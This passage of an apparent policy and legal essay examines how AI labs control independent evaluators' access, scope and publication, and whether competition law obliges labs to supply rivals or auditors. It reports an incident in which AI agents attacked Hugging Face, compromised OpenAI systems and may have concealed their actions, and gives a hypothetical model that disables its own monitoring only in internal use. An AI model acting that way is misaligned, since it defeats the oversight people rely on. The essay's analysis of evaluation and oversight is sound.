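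The lab may fear a damaging finding. That fear is partly commercial, since a hospital that reads about a dangerous fault may buy elsewhere. But the lab would be protecting its sales by keeping buyers uninformed, without making any competitor's product worse. It may also want to protect trade secrets, or worry that a written finding that its safeguards were inadequate could help someone who sues it.

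These motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour. A lab guarding trade secrets can let evaluators publish their conclusions as long as it removes technical details. A lab that fears a bad result will want to control the conclusions or when they appear. A lab worried about lawsuits might let outsiders study the model but not ask whether its staff had acted properly.

### Steering an audit

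It is easy to notice when a lab refuses outside evaluators, because customers and journalists can ask why nobody independent has tested the model. It is harder to notice when a lab admits an evaluator but controls the terms, because a report is still published and readers may not realise how little it covers.

A lab wouldn't have to lie to keep an independent evaluator from finding or reporting a problem, and it might have a good reason for any one of the decisions that had this effect. Suppose a model tries to switch off its own monitoring in about one long coding task in 200, but only in a version that the lab's staff use internally. If the lab gave the evaluator three days, enough for perhaps 50 such tasks, the evaluator would probably miss the behaviour. The lab could also limit the evaluation to biological weapons, supply only the version it plans to sell, or hire a firm that has never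 looked for this sort of problem. If the evaluator did find the behaviour, the lab could remove the relevant paragraph from the report as a trade secret, or hold the report back until after the launch.

Brundage and colleagues say that labs usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The labs can then substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

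Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo has an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators because it was preparing to become one, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype not intended for release, so an evaluator who tested only finished products would never have encountered it.

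### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) publishes the terms of the outside investigation into that incident in unusual detail. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, carried it out. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

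OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already published as a template for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which left out earlier incidents during training, going back to May, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators were not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI was investigating the matter itself. A company might well exclude the last two topics because it was worried about legal exposure, or because it had agreed to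 a two-day visit while its own inquiry was still going on.

The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

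The later visits led the investigators to significantly expand and revise their report. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps in their data, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. It also raised their limit for analysing text from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI deserves credit for this extra access, but it could have kept to the original two days without breaking any promise. The public would then have had a much less reliable account.

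A lab can influence an evaluator without making any threat. METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 of free API credits. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with labs, and that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

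### Who decides what the public can read

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as its staff. On September 18 more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and receive no payment that depended on their findings. They also asked each lab to embed several organisations with different expertise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists further conditions, including access to the company's board, protection from retaliation, and the same access to systems and data as the lab's internal assessors.

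Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs were worried about trade secrets.

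Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said its previous evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reserves a right to approve reports from firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve entire reports, but that it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

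Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that some evaluators' reports need its approval, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei promised.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

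METR's publications of November 5 show how such an arrangement works in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

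This pattern fits a concern for trade secrets better than a fear of bad findings, since Anthropic left a partly critical conclusion in place. But readers still can't check that conclusion. Reuters quotes another person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that information about a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider crucial intellectual property. The overlap is especially large here because METR was trying to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is also valuable information for competitors.

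An evaluator who has seen the hidden text can at least check whether the stated reason for a redaction is true. In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found the labels broadly appropriate, but noted that one of the redacted passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

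OpenAI has also given outside evaluators more access since August. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood had three weeks of deep access to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

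### Choosing the evaluator

A lab that chooses its own evaluator may be able to influence the findings without editing the report. On September 18, the day of the open letter, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. The letter's signatories had asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs, and Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

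Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. In its October update, it also said evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but the people who run its Anthropic business would probably not welcome a harsh report.

Charities such as METR avoid this problem by refusing payment, but critics doubt their independence too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top labs. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

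*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard also can't prevent evaluators from softening a report because they hope a lab will invite them back. METR's footnote suggests that this worry is reasonable, although METR's criticism of Anthropic in November suggests that the effect has limits.

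Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing. They also want standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a favourable auditor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on a lab's staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

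The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be describing the same conduct, since a researcher can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share something the evaluator was not cleared to see. The written policy, the messages and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke the same rules would help show whether OpenAI was right. Even if it was, its remaining staff may become more cautious with evaluators unless they know exactly what they may share. The nine researchers who helped METR in August would be much less useful if they had to ask a lawyer before answering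 each question.

### Evaluators who can work for only one lab

Competitors need evaluators too, so one lab's terms can affect the others. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion was to prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The labs worried that these evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals.

A lab could restrict competition by keeping the qualified auditors from working for its rivals, though not by merely turning an evaluator away. Developers need expert audits if their customers insist on them, and Illinois will require them of large frontier developers from 2028. Even if the lab didn't intend to, it would raise its rivals' costs by limiting their access to auditors, much as Alcoa allegedly did with electric power.

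Suppose six organisations can do deep safety audits, and each has two teams. Three large labs embed two organisations each, using one team from each organisation, which leaves six teams for smaller labs and for companies like Cursor that have begun to train their own models. Barring individual auditors from working for other developers would change nothing, because each team works in only one place anyway. But if the bar covers whole organisations, the six spare teams can't work for other developers either, so a fourth company can't get an audit. Customers who insist on one will then have to buy from one of the three large labs.

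It is unclear from Reuters' account whether the bar would apply to people or to organisations. A bar that lasts for a three-week test does little harm, but one attached to a five-year arrangement like Accenture's could keep an organisation away from other labs until 2031.

The real supply of auditors may not be much larger than in the example. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve member organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a bar on organisations working with rival labs would force it to give up one of them. METR signed with OpenAI a month after starting work at Anthropic, which suggests that neither lab has imposed such a bar on it.

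Exclusivity would also make it harder to compare labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so that it could assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside each company. If every lab had its own evaluator, a finding of "low risk" might mean something different at each one.

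Confidentiality is still a serious reason for a bar. Someone with employee-like access may learn how a lab trains its models and which promising ideas failed. If that person moves between two competing labs, a careless question in a meeting could give away months of research. A confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against this, because the first lab may never know whether its competitor had the idea independently. People who share Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers will also see a safety reason for the bar. And if labs can't have any exclusivity, they may give evaluators less access.

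Barring particular individuals from access would address most confidentiality concerns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model or which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the lab's premises and under a restrictive agreement.

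A lab might require an evaluator to wait before working for a competitor. Few people currently have the skills, so this would make evaluators even harder to find. An evaluator who spent three months at each of two labs and waited three months after each visit would be unavailable to both for half the year.

Reuters also mentions having lab employees watch the evaluators as they work. This would leave auditors free to work elsewhere, but the observers might learn how the tests work, and staff might speak less freely in front of them. Google has tried protecting the evaluator's secrets instead. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

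Competing labs could also supply some of the missing expertise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do so, and Curi notes that Elon Musk has suggested US and Chinese labs review each other's models. Like the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, such reviews would probably help large labs more than small developers.

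### Voluntary access and safe harbours

Labs can fairly reply that they already grant more access than the law requires. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack triggered neither California's duty to report serious incidents nor any duty to admit investigators. Mowshowitz similarly notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign the November agreements. If critics treat every redaction as a cover-up, labs may decide that admitting nobody is less trouble.

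The reply is a good defence of what the labs have done so far, but it also explains why they have so much influence over evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but that relying only on their goodwill was not sufficient. METR did not have this constraint when it assessed several Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, because the weights were public and it could work without the developers' involvement.

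Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a much larger group of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. Safe harbours are mainly for the outside auditors. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that terms of service forbidding "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws if a lab interprets the terms broadly. For example, if a university researcher sent a chatbot 20,000 automated prompts to measure how often it gives dangerous medical advice, the lab could call this prohibited data collection, close the account and threaten to sue.

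Under Stanford CRFM's proposal, the lab would commit not to take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement. The lab could still close the researcher's account, so someone halfway through a study would also need a promise about bans.

Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, presumably one where a reckless test harms someone and nobody is liable.

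Deciding whether competitors should qualify for safe harbours is harder, because a rival deployer also uses its audit results to improve its product. If safe harbours cover every company that claims to be doing safety research, a company that wants to distill the model will make that claim. If they exclude all competitors, the rival deployer's auditor loses protection too. A better rule would probably set conditions on what testers do, such as requiring them to report serious flaws to the lab and forbidding them to train models on the outputs.

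Even a generous safe harbour helps only people who can already access the model. It wouldn't have let the Hugging Face investigators query OpenAI's prototype, or given the public the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

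## Whether competition law obliges a lab to give access

Labs give rivals and evaluators access largely by choice. Competition law can require access, but only if the company has a great deal of market power and its refusal harms competition. US courts almost never impose such a duty. EU law has become more favourable to companies seeking access since 2025, so a rival deployer would have a better chance there, but an independent evaluator has little chance in either jurisdiction.

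### The American freedom to refuse

A US company can generally choose its customers and turn away rivals. But it must make that choice alone, as the law professor Erik Hovenkamp explains in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022). Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, also bars a dominant company from refusing rivals in order to gain or keep a monopoly by impairing their ability to compete.

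The best-known successful claim came from Highlands, which owned one of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. Ski Co. owned the other three, and for years the two companies sold a joint pass. After a dispute over how to divide the revenue, Ski Co. withdrew. Highlands then offered to pay full retail price for Ski Co.'s lift tickets to bundle them with its own, and Ski Co. refused. A jury found for Highlands, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The jury could reasonably have concluded that Ski Co. gave up profitable sales to weaken a smaller competitor.

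The Court narrowed this exception in *Trinko* (2004), a case about Verizon's failure to share a support system that competing phone companies needed. It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. Ski Co. had once cooperated by choice, but Verizon shared its network only because a statute required it to. Hovenkamp reports that most federal appeals courts now require proof that plaintiffs can almost never provide.

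Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* takes the current test for whether a monopolist must deal with a rival from a Federal Trade Commission case against Facebook. The test requires that the monopolist has dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit, and that it already sells the same product to similar customers. The monopolist must also have given up short-term profit to harm competition, with no other conceivable reason for doing so.

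Slawson applies this test to a hypothetical Microsoft that dominates cloud computing. If Microsoft had computing power to spare but stopped selling it to any AI company except OpenAI, a plaintiff would have an easy case. The plaintiff would lose if Microsoft used the power to improve its own models substantially, and would probably lose even if the models barely improved, because wanting a better model is a conceivable reason to stop selling. A lab that moved Cursor's computing capacity to its own coding tool could use the same defence.

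Testing for a sacrifice of profit can also miss harmful refusals. In Hart and Tirole's model, a supplier that buys one customer and cuts off the other raises its profit immediately, so it would pass the test. Hovenkamp similarly argues that the refusals most likely to exclude rivals are the least likely to meet the courts' requirements for liability.

Plaintiffs sometimes rely instead on the essential-facilities doctrine, which requires a monopolist to share a facility that rivals need and can't reasonably duplicate. But Hovenkamp points out that the Supreme Court has never recognised this as a separate doctrine, and that the doctrine largely overlaps with ordinary refusal-to-deal claims. Calling a frontier model an essential facility would therefore add little to a US case.

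### Bronner and Android Auto

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The traditional rule on refusals of access comes from *Bronner* (1998), a judgment of the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper and wanted a larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through Mediaprint's home-delivery network. According to the judgment, as reproduced by the legal archive BAILII, Mediaprint replied that the network had required a great investment and that being dominant did not oblige it to subsidise its competitors. The Court noted that Bronner could sell through shops or the post, and that nothing prevented it from setting up its own network.

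The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set out the conditions that follow from *Bronner*. The input must be indispensable to the company asking for it, the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from that company, and the dominant company must have no objective justification for refusing. An input normally isn't indispensable if a substitute exists, even a less advantageous one. Cursor would fail this test because it can buy models from Anthropic and Google.

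The Court relaxed the indispensability condition on February 25, 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel had asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google refused, first because only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later because of security concerns and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

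Enel would have struggled under *Bronner*, which requires access to be indispensable, because JuicePass could operate without Android Auto. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a refusal can be abusive even without indispensability if the dominant company built the platform partly for outsiders to use and access would make the outsider's product more attractive. The refusal may harm competition even if the outsider stays in business and grows.

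The Court accepted that Google could refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to develop the necessary template within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) highlights the Court's view that a company already serving some outsiders does not fundamentally change its business model by serving others.

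Lawyers disagree about how much of *Bronner* still applies. In Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026), Pablo Ibáñez Colomo observes that Mediaprint already delivered a competing newspaper, so Bronner's case would have come out differently under the new approach. Luc Peeperkorn replies in the comments that Mediaprint also printed that newspaper, so its publisher was buying a different service. He also argues that companies build digital platforms expecting outsiders to use them, so a duty to admit outsiders does little to discourage investment. A Google lawyer objects that Enel was asking for something that did not yet exist and took ten months to develop.

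In December 2025 the Court applied *Bronner* again in *Lukoil*, a Bulgarian case. A company can rely on the stricter conditions if it bought its infrastructure through a competitive procedure, even if public money helped build it. Macfarlanes' *Old economy, old rules* concludes that *Bronner* remains relevant to traditional physical infrastructure. SCL's *CJEU upholds Google’s €4.1 billion fine in competition law case* covers a July 2026 ruling on Google's terms for phone makers, which did not change the rules on refusals.

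The European Commission adopted its guidelines on September 3, 2026, and withdrew its 2009 guidance (*Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026). The new guidelines do not bind the EU courts. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes them as a retreat from a 2024 draft that would have let the Commission presume harm from several practices, including margin squeezes. The law firm Freshfields nevertheless thinks they lower the threshold for intervention and emphasise the rulings that help the Commission.

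Labs build their APIs for outsiders, so a dominant lab would find it hard to rely on *Bronner* when it refuses API access. It could rely on the case more easily for a model it uses only internally, because it can say it developed that model solely for its own needs. The law may therefore protect a lab better if it shares its strongest model with nobody than if it shares it with fifty partners. This could discourage programmes like Project Glasswing, though only at a lab that expects a court to find it dominant.

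### Whether any lab is dominant

Under the Commission's guidelines, a market share of 50 per cent or more, sustained over time, is evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40 per cent. US courts rarely find that a company has monopoly power if it has less than half the market.

These shares depend on which products the market includes. If it includes every frontier model sold through an API, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete in it, and none is clearly dominant. Shares can also change quickly, as xAI's rise and collapse on OpenRouter shows. The Commission accepts that a high share may be a poor sign of dominance in a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles.

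A claimant might propose a narrower market, such as models that can write working software exploits. Anthropic seemed well ahead in that market in April 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lead of a few months may be enough to harm a security firm that is denied access, but a court would probably not consider it lasting market power.

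A lab with a share below 40 per cent could still be dominant if its customers generally depend on it, or if its competitors face serious capacity limits. Such limits could easily matter in AI because computing power is scarce. If OpenAI cut off a deployer when Anthropic and Google had no spare capacity, OpenAI's market share would understate its power. Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity within hours, which suggests that OpenAI did not have this kind of power over Cursor.

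EU law also recognises collective dominance, in which several companies together hold a dominant position that none holds alone. They do not need an explicit agreement, but they must be able to monitor one another and deter any of them from departing from their common conduct. Anthropic's offer to Cursor is again evidence against collective dominance, since Anthropic did the opposite of what OpenAI was doing.

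Stucke and Ezrachi would object to waiting until one lab is clearly dominant. They report that many competition officials admit their agencies missed or underestimated how digital markets would come to favour a few winners, and they argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it later. But if a lab lacks market power and acts alone, neither section 2 nor Article 102 requires it to supply anyone.

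### Three claims against a dominant lab

The table shows how the rest of the US and EU tests would apply if a court found a lab dominant. It covers a deployer that the lab cut off after a change of owner, a deployer whose audit the lab won't support, and an independent evaluator.

| Question | Cut-off deployer | Deployer refused an audit | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Did the lab deal with it before? | Yes, under the old owner | Yes for the model, usually no for audits | Sometimes, usually without payment |
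| US: Does the lab sell the same thing to similar customers? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| US: Did the lab give up profit only to harm competition? | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | No |
| EU: Did the lab develop the input for outsiders? | Yes | The API, but not internal records | The API, but not internal records |
| EU: Could refusal restrict competition? | Yes, if substitutes are poor | Yes, if customers insist on audits | Not normally |
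| EU: What might justify refusal? | The new owner's conduct | Security, secrecy or cost | Security, secrecy or cost |

A deployer that a lab has cut off, such as Cursor, would probably lose in a US court on the question of the lab's motive. OpenAI said that it distrusted SpaceX, and xAI's admitted breach of contract makes that reason at least conceivable. A lab short of computing capacity may not have sacrificed profit either, because it can sell that capacity to someone else. Delay can also hurt a claim. In the Facebook case, the court would not base an injunction on refusals from years earlier.

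The same deployer has a much better argument in the EU. The Commission lists disrupting supply to an existing customer as a possible abuse if the customer competes downstream, follows normal commercial practices and places ordinary orders. The deployer would have to show that losing the model could restrict competition, but not that the model was indispensable. That would be difficult for Cursor if, as it said, OpenAI's models handled only 5 per cent of its traffic. A small deployer that had built its whole product around one model might have a better case.

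The lab would then have to justify the cut-off. The Commission accepts that protection against a customer's unfair conduct can be a justification, but the lab must support it with evidence and choose the least restrictive measure that works. A judge might ask why OpenAI could not have demanded stronger contractual protections in August, since it accepted them in December. OpenAI could answer that the December agreement depended on technical progress that had not yet happened in August.

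Under EU law, a lab generally can't justify denying access by arguing that the deployer's product is dangerous. The Commission cites the *Hilti* case (1991), in which a dominant maker of nail guns argued that competitors' nails were unsafe. The court held that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market because it considers them dangerous. A lab's concern about what its own model could do is different, and the Commission accepts genuine public-interest aims such as product safety. It regards an aim as genuine if legislation, official guidance or an impartial standards process has defined it.

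The deployer that was refused an audit is in a similar position to Enel. Its medical assistant works without an audit, as JuicePass worked without Android Auto, but hospitals would find it more attractive with one. If the audit is part of what makes API access useful, the lab may have to develop a way to support it. The Commission also counts slow responses to access requests as a possible abuse. This could help the rival whose auditor waits ten weeks while the hospitals choose a supplier within six.

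The lab would reply that incident records and a model without safeguards are separate inputs, which it created only for its own use. If a court agreed, *Bronner* would apply, and the rival would probably lose because it could switch to another lab's model or offer hospitals other evidence. The lab could also fairly object to the cost if every deployer wanted a different kind of audit, though charging a reasonable fee would partly answer this objection. Secure interfaces that keep the weights on the lab's servers could address some security concerns, and a judge might treat them as a less restrictive alternative to refusal.

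In the US, this claimant's case would be even harder because the lab had never sold audit access to anyone. If the lab had supported an audit by a bank it didn't compete with, that would help the claim, but the rival would still have to rule out staff time and confidentiality as conceivable reasons why the lab treated it differently from the bank.

### Whether an evaluator can show harm to competition

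An independent evaluator's claim to access fails even if the lab is a monopolist. METR, for example, doesn't sell a product that competes with Claude, so Anthropic would not protect or extend a monopoly by keeping it out. Under *Bronner*, the evaluator must need access in order to compete in a downstream market, and METR doesn't compete in one.

An evaluator could argue that Article 102 also protects consumers from lower quality and less choice. If nobody can test a dominant lab's model properly, buyers can't tell whether a competitor's model is safer, so a safer competitor may win fewer customers. That competitor would probably make a better claimant than the evaluator, because it would be the one losing sales. It would have to show that buyers would have switched if they had seen test results. Buyers might also distrust a lab that refuses audits, in which case refusing would help its competitors.

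A commercial auditor could have a stronger claim if the lab sold audits itself, because the lab might then use its control of the model to take business from competing auditors. Anthropic funds Accenture as an embedded evaluator, but that is not enough to support such a claim, because Anthropic doesn't sell audits and has no obvious reason to want a monopoly over them.

### Hovenkamp's wider duty and the investment objection

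Hovenkamp thinks US courts have made these claims too difficult because they treat two different kinds of refusal alike. Suppose a company builds the only satellites that can provide fast internet in rural areas. If it refuses to let competitors use the satellites to sell their own internet service, Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal because it protects the company's original monopoly. If it blocks competing internet phone services from its network so that customers must use its own, this is a secondary refusal because the company is using one monopoly to gain another.

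Hovenkamp would exempt primary refusals unless the company should share under another body of law, such as patent law or industry regulation. He would judge secondary refusals much as courts judge tying. A plaintiff would have to show that the refusal closed off an appreciable part of the second market, but would not have to meet today's much stricter requirements.

Under this proposal, barring a competitor from training a model on a lab's outputs would be a primary refusal, which would normally be lawful. Cutting off a code editor or a medical assistant would be a secondary refusal. Chatbots are harder to classify. ChatGPT is a separate product from the API, but much of what its users pay for is the model. A court that treated a competing chatbot as a secondary product might force the lab to share most of what it had invested in.

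The main objection to a wider duty is that companies will invest less if they have to share the results. Suppose a lab can train a model for 900 and expects to earn 600 by selling access and 500 from its own products, for a profit of 200. If a duty to supply rivals cut its product earnings to 250 without raising its access fees, the lab would expect to lose 50. It would not train the model, and rival deployers would have no model to buy access to.

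Hovenkamp accepts this objection for primary refusals but thinks it is much weaker for secondary ones. The satellite company would keep its internet monopoly and lose only the chance to extend it, and tying law already limits that kind of gain. In the example, customers who moved to rivals would also bring in access fees. If those fees rose by more than 50, training the model would still be worthwhile.

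Much therefore depends on the price a court would let the lab charge. Opponents of a wider duty doubt that courts have the expertise to supervise such arrangements. An order to supply Cursor would have to cover computing capacity, speed and access to new models as well as price, and it might need revising every few months. If the court set the price too low, the lab would have a reason to degrade the service, as Rey and Tirole observed of regulated networks.

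Forced sharing could also give the buyer less reason to invest, a point the Commission makes in defending the *Bronner* conditions. Cursor, for example, trains its own model, Composer, and might spend less on it if the law guaranteed access to OpenAI's best model. But most deployers can't afford to train a frontier model under any rule, so the argument is stronger for Cursor than for a small medical company.

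### When labs refuse together

The law is much stricter when competitors agree on whom to refuse. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 is the EU equivalent. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that any company is a monopolist, which removes the greatest obstacle in the earlier claims. A lab acting alone can probably turn away a commercial auditor lawfully because its reports are harsh, but if three labs agree to do so, the auditor could lose most of its customers at once, and competition among auditors would suffer.

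Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under section 1 on September 18, 2026, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing AI products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the US.

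Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

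They do not accuse the labs of inventing the safety concerns. But good intentions may not be a defense under US law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The labs could still argue that their statements never amounted to an agreement. Amodei's call for cooperation and his competitors' approval don't by themselves show that anyone promised to delay a particular model.

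The suit is about the pace of development, but joint rules on audits could create similar risks. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body before Amodei's essay. If such a body only published a common test for dangerous abilities, the legal risk would be fairly low, because each lab could still choose its own auditors, customers and release dates.

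The risk would be higher if the labs agreed to admit only auditors on a shared list. A new auditor left off the list would have almost nobody to work for. The labs might also agree to supply only deployers that had passed a particular audit. This could be sensible for a medical product, but the labs would be setting entry conditions for their own competitors, and a $300,000 audit would burden a start-up far more than it would OpenAI. An agreement on what evaluators may publish could also reduce competition, because no lab could win customers by allowing more candid reports. A joint ban on evaluators working for more than one lab would also be riskier than the same ban by a single lab, which can argue that it is protecting its own secrets.

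The Commission's guidelines suggest how to design a safer standards body. They draw on a 2023 ruling about football's governing bodies, which both set rules for competitions and made money from them. A dominant organisation that does both may be breaking the law if it can exclude competitors at its discretion. Its criteria and procedures need to be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. Labs that wrote audit rules while selling products subject to them would have the same conflict of interest, so they would be wise to let outsiders decide which auditors and deployers qualify.

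The consumers who sued complain that the labs acted without regulation or an antitrust exemption. They say they do not object to the labs asking Congress for either.

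## Rules that would guarantee access

A legislature can require a lab to give access to its model without proof that the lab is dominant. It could make labs supply rivals on equal terms, give deployers what they need to show that their products are safe, or give independent evaluators access. EU law now requires some help for deployers and some outside testing. Neither the EU nor the US has passed a law that specifically makes AI labs supply their rivals.

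| Who wants access | EU rules | US rules | Proposals |
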